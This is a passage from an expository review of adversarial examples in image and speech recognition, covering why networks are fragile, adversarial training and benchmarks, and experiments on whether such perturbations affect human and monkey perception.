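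Researchers also disagree about how real the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a pattern is truly useful only if it helps under different kinds of training, and that the patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues don't meet this standard. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and a change to one can disturb others.

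The perturbations can also contain patterns that people recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image, and recognisable shapes appeared, including a frog. Averaging removes what is specific to each network, so this suggests that perturbations combine network-specific patterns with features shared across networks, some of which people can see.

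### The link to ordinary errors in noise

If the boundary between a network's right and wrong answers is roughly flat, even rare mistakes in random noise mean that there must be errors very close to the clean image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated this distance in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

They measure distance by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of n numbers has a typical length of σ√n. But only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has a standard deviation of just σ, however large n is. If a share μ of noisy images crosses the boundary, its distance from the clean image is

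d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 of the brightness range has a length of about 5.54. If this noise makes a network misclassify the photograph 1% of the time, there must be a misclassified image at a distance of 0.23 from the original, 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise rarely reaches that image because almost all of its length points in other directions.

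Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors they could find for several networks, and the distances were close for most images. In one case, random noise made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle once in a thousand tries. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search accepted any wrong answer, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. So the formula can be roughly right about one wrong class and still be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

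The formula helps explain why networks that now outperform people in noise can remain easy to fool. If better training cut the error rate in the example from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48. The network would be almost perfect in noise, but the nearest error would still be more than ten times closer than a typical noisy image.

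Resistance to noise and resistance to computed perturbations are only partly linked. Training on random noise made networks moderately more resistant to computed perturbations, and training on computed perturbations helped with noise and blur. But on the most severe loss of contrast, training on computed perturbations reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. One network for handwritten digits learned to resist small perturbations but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary wasn't close to flat. Results were also mixed in the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, where the network with the strongest adversarial training did slightly worse on degraded photographs overall.

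### Too little training data

A network may also need far more examples to learn to resist perturbations than to classify ordinary images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple artificial task with two classes, in which the examples of each class scatter evenly around a central point. One example can be enough to learn to classify new points with 99% accuracy, but learning to resist perturbations of a fixed size requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each example, whatever the learning method.

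Real photographs are more complicated, but an experiment on CIFAR-10 produced the pattern the theory predicts. A network trained against perturbations learned to classify almost all its training images correctly under attack, but this robustness carried over poorly to new images. It classified about 87% of new images correctly when they were unaltered, but only 47% under attack.

The amount of extra data depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made up of only two possible values, such as black and white pixels. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes small perturbations and needs no more data than usual. This may be why networks for handwritten digits reached about 90% under attack while networks for CIFAR-10 could not reach 50%. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, also concludes that the need for more data depends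 on how the examples are distributed.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra examples can sometimes widen the gap between robust and ordinary networks, so data alone may not solve the problem. The theory of Schmidt and colleagues also concerns what networks need when they are trained to be robust. It gives no reason to expect that more ordinary recordings or photographs would be enough, because ordinary training still rewards faint patterns.

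### Perturbed speech

Speech recognisers have the same weakness. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings. In every case they could alter the recording so that DeepSpeech, a recogniser of the time, returned exactly the chosen sentence. They could also make it transcribe classical music as speech, or return nothing when someone was speaking.

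The average perturbation was at −31 dB, meaning that the largest sample in the recording was about 35 times the largest in the perturbation. This figure compares peaks, whereas an SNR compares average power. Speech has high peaks and many quiet moments, so its average power is well below its peak. If the speech peaks 15 dB above its average and the perturbation peaks 5 dB above its own, the SNR is 31 − 15 + 5 = 21 dB, close to the 18 dB of an image perturbation of 8/255. Random noise at that level would have little effect on a modern recogniser.

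Each additional letter in the chosen sentence required about 0.1 dB more distortion. The average distortion rose to −20 dB when the original audio was music, and to −18 dB when the chosen sentence had as many letters as DeepSpeech could produce. The attack also required full access to the recogniser, and the researchers fed the altered file directly into it. A perturbation played through a loudspeaker would have to work despite echoes, background noise and the effects of the microphone.

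Whether people can hear a perturbation depends on the surrounding sound as well as the perturbation's level in decibels. A faint hiss may be obvious in a pause but inaudible during a loud vowel, an effect called energetic masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) uses this effect to hide the perturbation under the speech. The recogniser still receives the hidden sound as numbers and can respond to it. A perturbation hidden this way can have more energy than an audible one, so a low SNR doesn't necessarily make it easier to notice.

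Small computed perturbations also defeat Whisper, which recognises speech in ordinary noise better than many listeners. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, fooled every size of Whisper on a large majority of recordings. Some perturbations made it transcribe a sentence the researchers had chosen. It was no more robust than previously tested recognisers against perturbations meant only to cause mistakes. The researchers could also make the multilingual versions much less accurate by causing errors in the part that identifies the language.

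Training on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied speech made Whisper robust to noise, but not comparably robust to computed perturbations. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) still describes Whisper as highly vulnerable, and reports that researchers have moved from perturbing one recording at a time to creating short sounds that can disrupt many recordings.

Speech language models are vulnerable too, and the effect of a perturbation again depends heavily on its direction. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) added random noise to perturbations designed to disrupt such models. A little noise made little difference, but once the noise was about as large as the perturbation, the attack gradually became less effective because the noise disturbed the perturbation's direction. Adding noise might therefore offer some protection, but an attacker who expects it can look for a perturbation that still works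 when noise is added.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The most reliable defence has been adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed against it. The training program looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ no larger than ε ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation, and the loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each batch of images, the program searches for the perturbations that most increase the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. As the weights change, the old perturbations stop being the most harmful, so the program must keep computing new ones.

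Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits, and the error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, because random noise seldom shifts an image in a direction that causes errors. The improved network still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence, averaging 81.4%.

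Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, with about four times as many passes through the network if the program takes three steps to find each perturbation. It also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation predicts this loss because the network has to stop using patterns that are useful but fragile. They add that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inevitable, and describe artificial tasks in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

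Researchers have tried to reduce the loss by protecting some of the useful patterns. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) leave the most important parts of each image, as marked by people or estimated by another network, unperturbed during training. They report better accuracy on clean images while the network remains highly robust, with the greatest improvement against small perturbations, which matter most in practice because people in the study almost always missed them.

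To compare defences, researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an undefended network that correctly identified 95.8% of unaltered faces got none right when the perturbation size was about 8/255.

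Networks with adversarial training do much better. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of four of the strongest such networks for ImageNet on 1,000 photographs, with perturbations no larger than 4/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
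| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 photographs, the robust figures are uncertain by about plus or minus three percentage points, so the difference between the last two networks could be due to chance. The two larger networks did better on both measures, but they also had different designs, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, so size may not be the main reason.

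Even Swin-L classified only 62.3% of the photographs correctly under AutoAttack. A single longer attack left 63.9% correct. Swin-L's true robust accuracy could be lower than either figure, because a better attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed.

Researchers have put a lot of effort into this problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10, the most popular test, and 30 for ImageNet on RobustBench, the main leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 networks all date from 2018 to 2024. A high rank is weak evidence that a network resists other kinds of perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leading CIFAR-10 networks from the March 2026 leaderboard. Their accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average when the attacker could choose among several ways of limiting the size of the change. The networks had mostly learned to resist one type of perturbation, much as the 2018 networks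 of Geirhos and colleagues had learned to cope only with the noise they trained on.

### Large multimodal models in 2026

Vision-language models usually use a network called a vision encoder to turn an image into a list of numbers for the language model. If a perturbation changes those numbers, even a capable language model works from a false description of the picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked only the encoder and concluded that current models remain vulnerable.

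Companies usually keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders have to attack them with perturbations computed on networks they can inspect. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports perturbations that transfer well to several of the most advanced models. Such tests can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because a direct attack might succeed where a transferred one failed. Outsiders therefore can't measure a figure for these models that is comparable with Swin-L's 62.3%.

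*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested several ways of cleaning up perturbed images before large vision-language models receive them, and found these methods only marginally effective. It recommends that researchers try adversarial training or ways of detecting perturbed images instead. Adversarial training would take a lot of computation, since the program would have to compute new perturbations throughout the training of a very large model.

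## Whether adversarial perturbations affect people and monkeys

Researchers can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so they have to attack a person as outsiders attack a company's private model, without access to the gradient. This makes the usual comparison unequal, because the network faces the worst perturbation that a program can find for it, while people mostly face perturbations made for other targets. If people resist these perturbations, they may be robust, or they may have weaknesses that nobody knows how to find.

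A program can compute a network's whole gradient at once. To estimate a person's gradient, an experimenter could try changing one number in an image at a time and asking what the person sees. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so if each person made 96 judgements, it would take 2,048 people to get a single answer for each number. Those single answers would be useless, because a slight change to one pixel has almost no effect on what people report.

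People probably have adversarial examples too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise applies to any classifier, human or machine. People misclassify some noisy images, so some of the images they would misclassify should lie closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy does. These may differ from the images that a network misclassifies.

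The distance from a photograph to the nearest image a person would misclassify is hard to estimate. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 of the brightness range made a person misclassify a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels once in a hundred times. If the boundary between their right and wrong answers were flat, Ford's formula would put the nearest error at a typical change of about 0.15 of a brightness step per pixel, which is too small for an ordinary screen to display. The formula probably doesn't carry over to people unchanged, because some human errors come from lapses of attention or random activity in the eye and brain. Those errors aren't evidence of how close the nearest misclassified image is.

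### Brief glimpses of strongly perturbed images

Elsayed and colleagues did several things to help perturbations transfer to people. They computed each one against ten networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They also allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps, which can lower the SNR to 6 dB for a photograph with a standard deviation of 64. People could see these perturbations, but the original object was still recognisable.

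Thirty-eight people saw the images for about 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions) and pressed one of two buttons. In one session they told cats from dogs, in another spiders from snakes, and in a third broccoli from cabbage. The researchers perturbed each image towards the other class in its pair, for example a cat towards "dog".

A strong perturbation might cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and general appearance but breaks its match with the object underneath. The control worked well on two networks that were not used to compute the perturbations. They classified only 6% to 17% of the images correctly with the perturbation upright, compared with 85% to 95% when it was upside down.

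People made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones, but the difference was much smaller (95% confidence interval 4 to 9 percentage points). Each person could take part in up to three sessions, which gave 91 combinations of person and image group. Accuracy was lower with the real perturbation in 61 of these, compared with about half expected by chance. The effect was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

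In a further condition, neither button was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. The perturbations in this condition had a slightly larger limit of 40 steps. In all three groups, people chose the answer that the perturbation favoured more often than chance, so the perturbations carried some information about a particular class. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

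Veerabadran and colleagues present the two-button experiment again as their Experiment 1, with the same 38 people, so it isn't a replication. They also had 50 other people classify the cats and dogs with no time limit. This group got 13.5% wrong with the real perturbations and 8.9% wrong with the flipped ones, so the brief exposure can't be the only reason for the effect. But they acknowledge that a perturbation of this size may hide the parts of the animal that matter most, and that the flipped version may cover less important parts. This could explain some of the original effect.

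Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. They offer two explanations. With more time, feedback from later stages of processing in the brain may correct the first impression, which would make people more robust than a network without feedback. Alternatively, people may remain vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without feedback. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because all its perturbations came from such networks.

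### Small perturbations and unlimited time

In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, computed on six networks. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the choice, and even a weak effect of the perturbations could be detected.

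The researchers compared the versions in three ways. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded the 50% expected from guessing, in percentage points, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

| People | The two versions | Example of the question | Bias towards the networks' answer |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 389 | A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to the networks | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 |
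| 396 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", or with the mirror image of that perturbation | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | Another object perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? (or a truck?) | 5 to 7 |

Each comparison has a weakness that another one avoids. In the first, the perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. In the second, the real perturbation looks more distorted than its mirror image, so people might have used distortion as a clue, although a control experiment showed no sign that they did. The third gives the best evidence, because people saw the same pair of images under both questions and their choices shifted with the question. Sharpness or distortion alone can't easily explain that shift. However, the question sounds absurd when the picture shows an omelette, and people may have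 understood it in different ways.

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at a size of two brightness steps. It didn't depend on a few unusual images, and people were no more sensitive to the most conspicuous perturbations than to the others.

At two steps in the third comparison, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, while a neural network chose it on 85.3%. This network wasn't one of the six used to compute the perturbations, so the people and the network both faced an attack made for other systems. That makes the comparison fairer than most, although the network was still far more similar to those six networks than a human brain is.

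People would score 52% if the perturbation decided their answer on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. By the same calculation, it decided about 71% of the network's answers. Someone who made 96 such choices would pick the favoured version about 50 times instead of 48, and luck alone typically shifts that number by about five. Researchers can therefore detect the bias only by combining the answers of hundreds of people.

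The question people were asked matters as much as the percentage. A network under attack misnames the object, whereas people were choosing between two pictures of an omelette and could do so without mistaking it for a cat. The perturbation slightly changed their comparisons, but when people had to classify single images, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

These results still count against the idea that the perturbations are meaningless noise to people. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns in natural images. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues, who found that perturbations contain patterns that help a network recognise ordinary photographs. People seem to give those patterns very little weight when the object is in plain view. The overlap is also loose, since the correlation across images between people's bias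 and that of a separate network was only 0.13 to 0.29.

In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations of 16 steps computed on vision transformers with ones computed on convolutional networks. They more often chose the transformers' version as looking like the class that both attacks aimed for. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people tended to prefer versions with stronger edges. But when the researchers tested each kind separately against chance, people chose the favoured version on 52.5% of trials for transformers and 51.5% for convolutional networks, and the difference between these rates isn't reliable.

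Both teams raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to change how trustworthy the person seems. Neither tested this, since their experiments measured choices about animals, vegetables and household objects. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a tiny bias could affect many people across a whole population. But someone who glances at a photograph online isn't comparing two versions of it, and the ordinary content of the picture would have far more influence than the alteration.

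### Guessing what the machine saw

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) mostly used "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular but which a network confidently labels as an object. One showed a round golden blob that AlexNet labeled a bagel. Participants learned that a machine had given these images surprising labels, and had to guess them.

In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from the same set, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. They also picked it more often than chance when the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for an image of a golden blob. The researchers then offered all 48 labels at once, and in one version asked people what the image was. Further experiments used patterns like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small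 patch of noise, and 3D computer models of objects with misleading textures.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people agreed with the machine (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020). The table gives both measures.

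| What people had to choose | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of 48 labels, naming the image | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| One of eight static patterns to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
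| The machine's reading of an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| The machine's label for a photograph with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| The machine's label for a solid object | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, someone had to match the machine on only two of the 48 images to count as agreeing with it. Half of those who matched it on exactly one also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on half or more of the images. The share of people who counted as agreeing is still good evidence that people weren't guessing, but it makes it seem that they chose the machine's label more often than they did.

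People's agreement with the network also depended heavily on the answers they could choose from. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and gave people four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images. When the wrong labels also suited the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, only just above the 25% expected from guessing. One image contained a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People could apparently use the colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels, but not to pick "volcano" from the suitable ones.

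A lower score like this isn't a neutral measure of agreement either, because the experimenters picked competing labels that resembled the image. The test with 48 labels is more neutral. In that test, people chose the network's label about five times as often as expected by chance, but they still disagreed with the network on nine images out of ten.

Agreement also varied with the image. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced the best image for each label with the worst one made by the same method, people's agreement with the network fell from well above chance to below it, although the network was equally confident about both images. For static patterns the researchers generated themselves, people agreed with the network no more often than chance, and agreement was not reliably above chance for any single image. Some static patterns in the earlier experiments, by contrast, contained a faint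 object near the centre that was visible on close inspection.

Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label, because images that fool many networks might have more in common with human perception. People again did better than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Two networks chosen at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%.

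The original finding partly holds. A few fooling images do look like their labels, such as one that plainly shows a chain-link fence. Others share a colour, a curve or a repeating pattern with the object, and people can use this to pick the label when the answer options are helpful. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that people and networks generally interpret such images in the same way.

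Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies to this disagreement. Someone who would never call the golden blob a bagel may still know which of its features resemble one. Zhou and Firestone point out that a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog. A standard classifier can't express this difference, so on this view networks may seem stranger than they are.

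The results with competing labels show that this argument is incomplete. The networks had all 1,000 labels available, including the ones that people found equally suitable, and were still more than 99% confident in their own choice. A forced choice explains why a network must give some label, but not why it rates "volcano" so far above "table lamp".

Limits of the eye could also hide what people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda picture that a network classifies as a gibbon. They argue that this may reflect the resolution of the eye or the screen and have little to do with how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that people also disagree with networks about plainly visible images, including objects in unusual poses and pictures with altered colours, so the eye's limits can't be the main reason for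 the disagreement. Both points can be right, since they concern different images. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by using changes that an ordinary screen can show.

### Models that stand in for the brain

Researchers can fit a network to brain recordings or a person's answers, rather than use one trained only to classify photographs, and then compute gradients through it. These gradients still only estimate what would affect the brain, but a network that matches the brain more closely should produce perturbations that transfer better.

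Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Li Yuan and colleagues tested altered pictures on monkeys and people. Yuan's group trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They then used the network to change pictures towards a chosen category, for example to make the neurons respond to a human face as if it were a monkey's. Monkeys and people both shifted their answers in the predicted direction. However, the changes were easy to see, and a person could have guessed what they were meant to suggest. The experiment is good evidence that a model of neurons can guide changes in perception, but it doesn't show that changes too small to notice can alter what people or monkeys perceive.

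In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues designed perturbations to change the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. They reported that the neurons were about as sensitive to these perturbations as adversarially trained artificial networks were. This challenges the assumption that biological vision is robust because each of its neurons is robust. It doesn't mean that the monkeys misrecognised anything, because the brain combines the activity of many neurons, and a perturbation that changes one neuron's response may not change the combined answer.

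Adversarial training also seems to make a network a better model of human perception. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, summarise a 2023 experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations from standard networks did not change what people saw. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted people's answers, even though the changes to the images were still small overall. This is probably because an attacker can't change such a network's answer with faint patterns alone and has to alter things that people can see, such as shapes and edges.

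The failure of the standard networks doesn't necessarily conflict with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. Asking people to name an object can easily miss an effect that changes only a few in a hundred choices between two nearly identical pictures. Gaziv's result matters more for human robustness because it suggests that earlier experiments underestimated how much a limited change to an image can affect people, since they used unsuitable networks to find such changes.

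If a perturbation makes most people see a different object even with unlimited time, their answer is not obviously wrong just because it differs from the label people gave the clean image. The perturbation may have turned the picture into a picture of something else. Elsayed and colleagues note that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

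Wei and colleagues also fitted models to individual people. They first generated handwritten digits that different networks classified differently, for example as a 3 and as a 7. They used a diffusion model, a program that builds an image by removing noise step by step, to keep the digits looking like real handwriting. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people to nearly 20,000 of these digits. Training on those answers made the networks about 20 percentage points better at predicting people's answers. Further training on one person's answers added about five points for that person.

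The researchers then tried to make two people disagree. Eighteen people each labelled 500 digits, and the researchers trained a model on each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of people, they generated about 180 new digits that one person's model classified as one number and the other person's model classified as another. The two people split between these two numbers about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of digits. When they split, each person chose the number their own model had predicted about 12 percentage points more often than before.

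The second figure is more interesting, because a merely ambiguous digit would split people without favouring either direction. The models had evidently learned something about how particular people read untidy digits. But the effect on the total number of splits was small, and the paper's description of this as precise manipulation is too strong. The digits were also new images made to be ambiguous. Someone who reads a shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 as a 7 hasn't made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a small change can make people misread a clear digit.

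### Noticing a perturbation and being swayed by it

People can notice that someone has tampered with an image and still recognise what it shows. They might also be influenced by a change they didn't notice. An experiment on whether people detect a change therefore can't establish whether the change influences them, and vice versa.

Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and the others perturbed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps. Before starting, they saw examples of clean and perturbed photographs. People did poorly with the smallest perturbations. Most noticed perturbations of four steps, and over 80% noticed those of eight.

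An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same collection of bird photographs identified 73.7% of the clean ones correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.15% with perturbations of one step, which people usually overlook. Redgrave and Czajka consider this especially important where a person supervises the machine.

The participants knew that many of the images had been altered and had seen what to look for. Someone who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less, so the detection rates best describe people who have been warned. But the participants saw only one image at a time, and a clean copy beside it would have made small differences easier to find.

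That difference in method makes it hard to say whether people can be swayed by perturbations they don't notice. Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly with changes of two steps, and Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight bias at the same size. But Veerabadran and colleagues' participants could compare two versions side by side for as long as they wanted, and may have seen small differences. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to ask people which of two images looks more like a cat and also whether they can see any difference between them, then look for a bias among those who can't.

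It is better established that people can see a perturbation and still classify the image correctly. Elsayed and colleagues used visible perturbations of 32 steps, yet people with no time limit still classified about 86% of the cats and dogs correctly. A person who notices the damage may also decide to look again or distrust the picture. A standard classifier can't do this unless its designers add a separate way to detect altered inputs.

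According to Veerabadran and colleagues, a 2019 fMRI study by Han and colleagues found that early visual cortex responds differently to adversarial perturbations and to random noise. The brain must register some difference between the two for perturbations to affect behaviour differently from noise. But a response in early visual cortex doesn't mean that the person notices the perturbation or that it affects their answer.

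### Tests with sound

Researchers have also tested people on adversarial sound. Lepori and Firestone found that listeners often understood more of the garbled commands than their transcriptions suggested. But the best-known of these experiments, like Zhou and Firestone's with fooling images, used stimuli that were already strange, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations.

An experimenter could adapt the paired-image test to speech by making two copies of one recording of a word such as "table". They would perturb one copy towards "cable" and the other towards "fable", play both, and ask listeners which sounds more like "cable". As with the omelettes, both copies would come from the same original, and asking about "fable" as well would show whether the answer depended on the question. Listeners can't hear the two copies at the same time, so they would have to compare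 them from memory, which might hide a small bias.

Louder speech can mask a perturbation completely, a problem with no close equivalent in the image experiments. A fully masked perturbation can't influence the listener, so the experiment would test the ear more than how people recognise words. A test of recognition would need perturbations that are faint but still audible, and a separate check that each listener can detect them.

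## Whether human-like design makes networks robust

If people owe their robustness to some feature of the eye, ear or brain, building that feature into a network should make the network more robust. Researchers have tried this with several features, but the results can be misleading, because a defence may only make a network's errors harder for a standard attack to find, without removing them. This happens when the gradient no longer points towards the nearest error, which is called gradient masking, and it leaves the network about as fragile as before. Researchers check for it with adaptive attacks, which they tailor to the particular defence.

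### A front end modelled on early visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of vision in the cortex. Networks whose activity better predicted the neurons' responses tended to classify more images correctly under very small computed perturbations (correlation 0.85).

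They then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed model of V1. Each filter in the model responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in one part of the image, with settings drawn from measurements of monkey neurons. The next step imitates two kinds of V1 cell, one that responds only to stripes in an exact position and one that tolerates small shifts. The last step adds random noise, because a real neuron responds differently each time it receives the same picture. The variance of the noise equals the size of the response. A typical response in the model is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57 and is often larger than the response.

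The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each version of ResNet-50 classified correctly. The last column gives the average accuracy under six attacks, which either changed each pixel by at most one brightness step or kept the total change similarly small.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| V1 front end | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
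| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Trained with noise and repainted photographs | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

The V1 front end did nearly as well as adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on clean photographs. It hardly helped with corruptions overall, and it made the network worse on fog and low contrast.

Most of the protection depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly. When Dapello and colleagues trained the network with noise and then switched it off, more than half of the improvement remained, so the noise did more than interfere with the attack. Training with noisy responses apparently led the later layers to rely on patterns that are harder to disrupt. The filters mattered too, since adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of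 the total benefit.

Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, doubted that the attacks were strong enough. One pointed out that later attacks had defeated almost all earlier defences of this kind, and asked the researchers to average the gradient over more samples of the noise. When they did, accuracy against changes of one brightness step fell only from about 29% to 26%. The ordinary network's accuracy was 0.8%, so the improvement was real for changes of that size.

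The robustness gained from a V1 front end largely disappears when image changes are as large as researchers normally allow. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the front end on a small network for CIFAR-10 and allowed changes of eight brightness steps. Under one attack, the network got 9.5% of the images right, slightly less than guessing would give, while a similar network with adversarial training got 31.5%. Under AutoAttack, usually the harder test, the two looked about equal, with 27.6% for the V1 network and 26.2% for the adversarially trained one. A network is no more robust than its score under the most successful attack, so the scores to compare are 9.5% and 26.2%.

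Su and Kempe also replaced the V1 model with a standard mathematical transform that separates an image into patterns of different sizes and uses no data from monkeys. With simple random noise added, this network got up to 24.8% of images right under the attack that had reduced the V1 network to 9.5%. Similarly, Dapello and colleagues had found that drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of copying how often each occurs in monkeys, made little difference to robustness. Filters at several scales combined with noise may therefore matter more than a close match to V1.

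*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues the opposite, at least for networks with V1-like front ends. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex and leaves out the V1 noise. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes a network trained both to classify photographs and to predict recordings from monkey V1, which then relied more on the important parts of each image. *Monkey upload* instead matches several stages of a network to the monkey's visual system, on the grounds that V1 itself is highly sensitive to slight changes in an image. If that is right, V1 is an unlikely source of human robustness.

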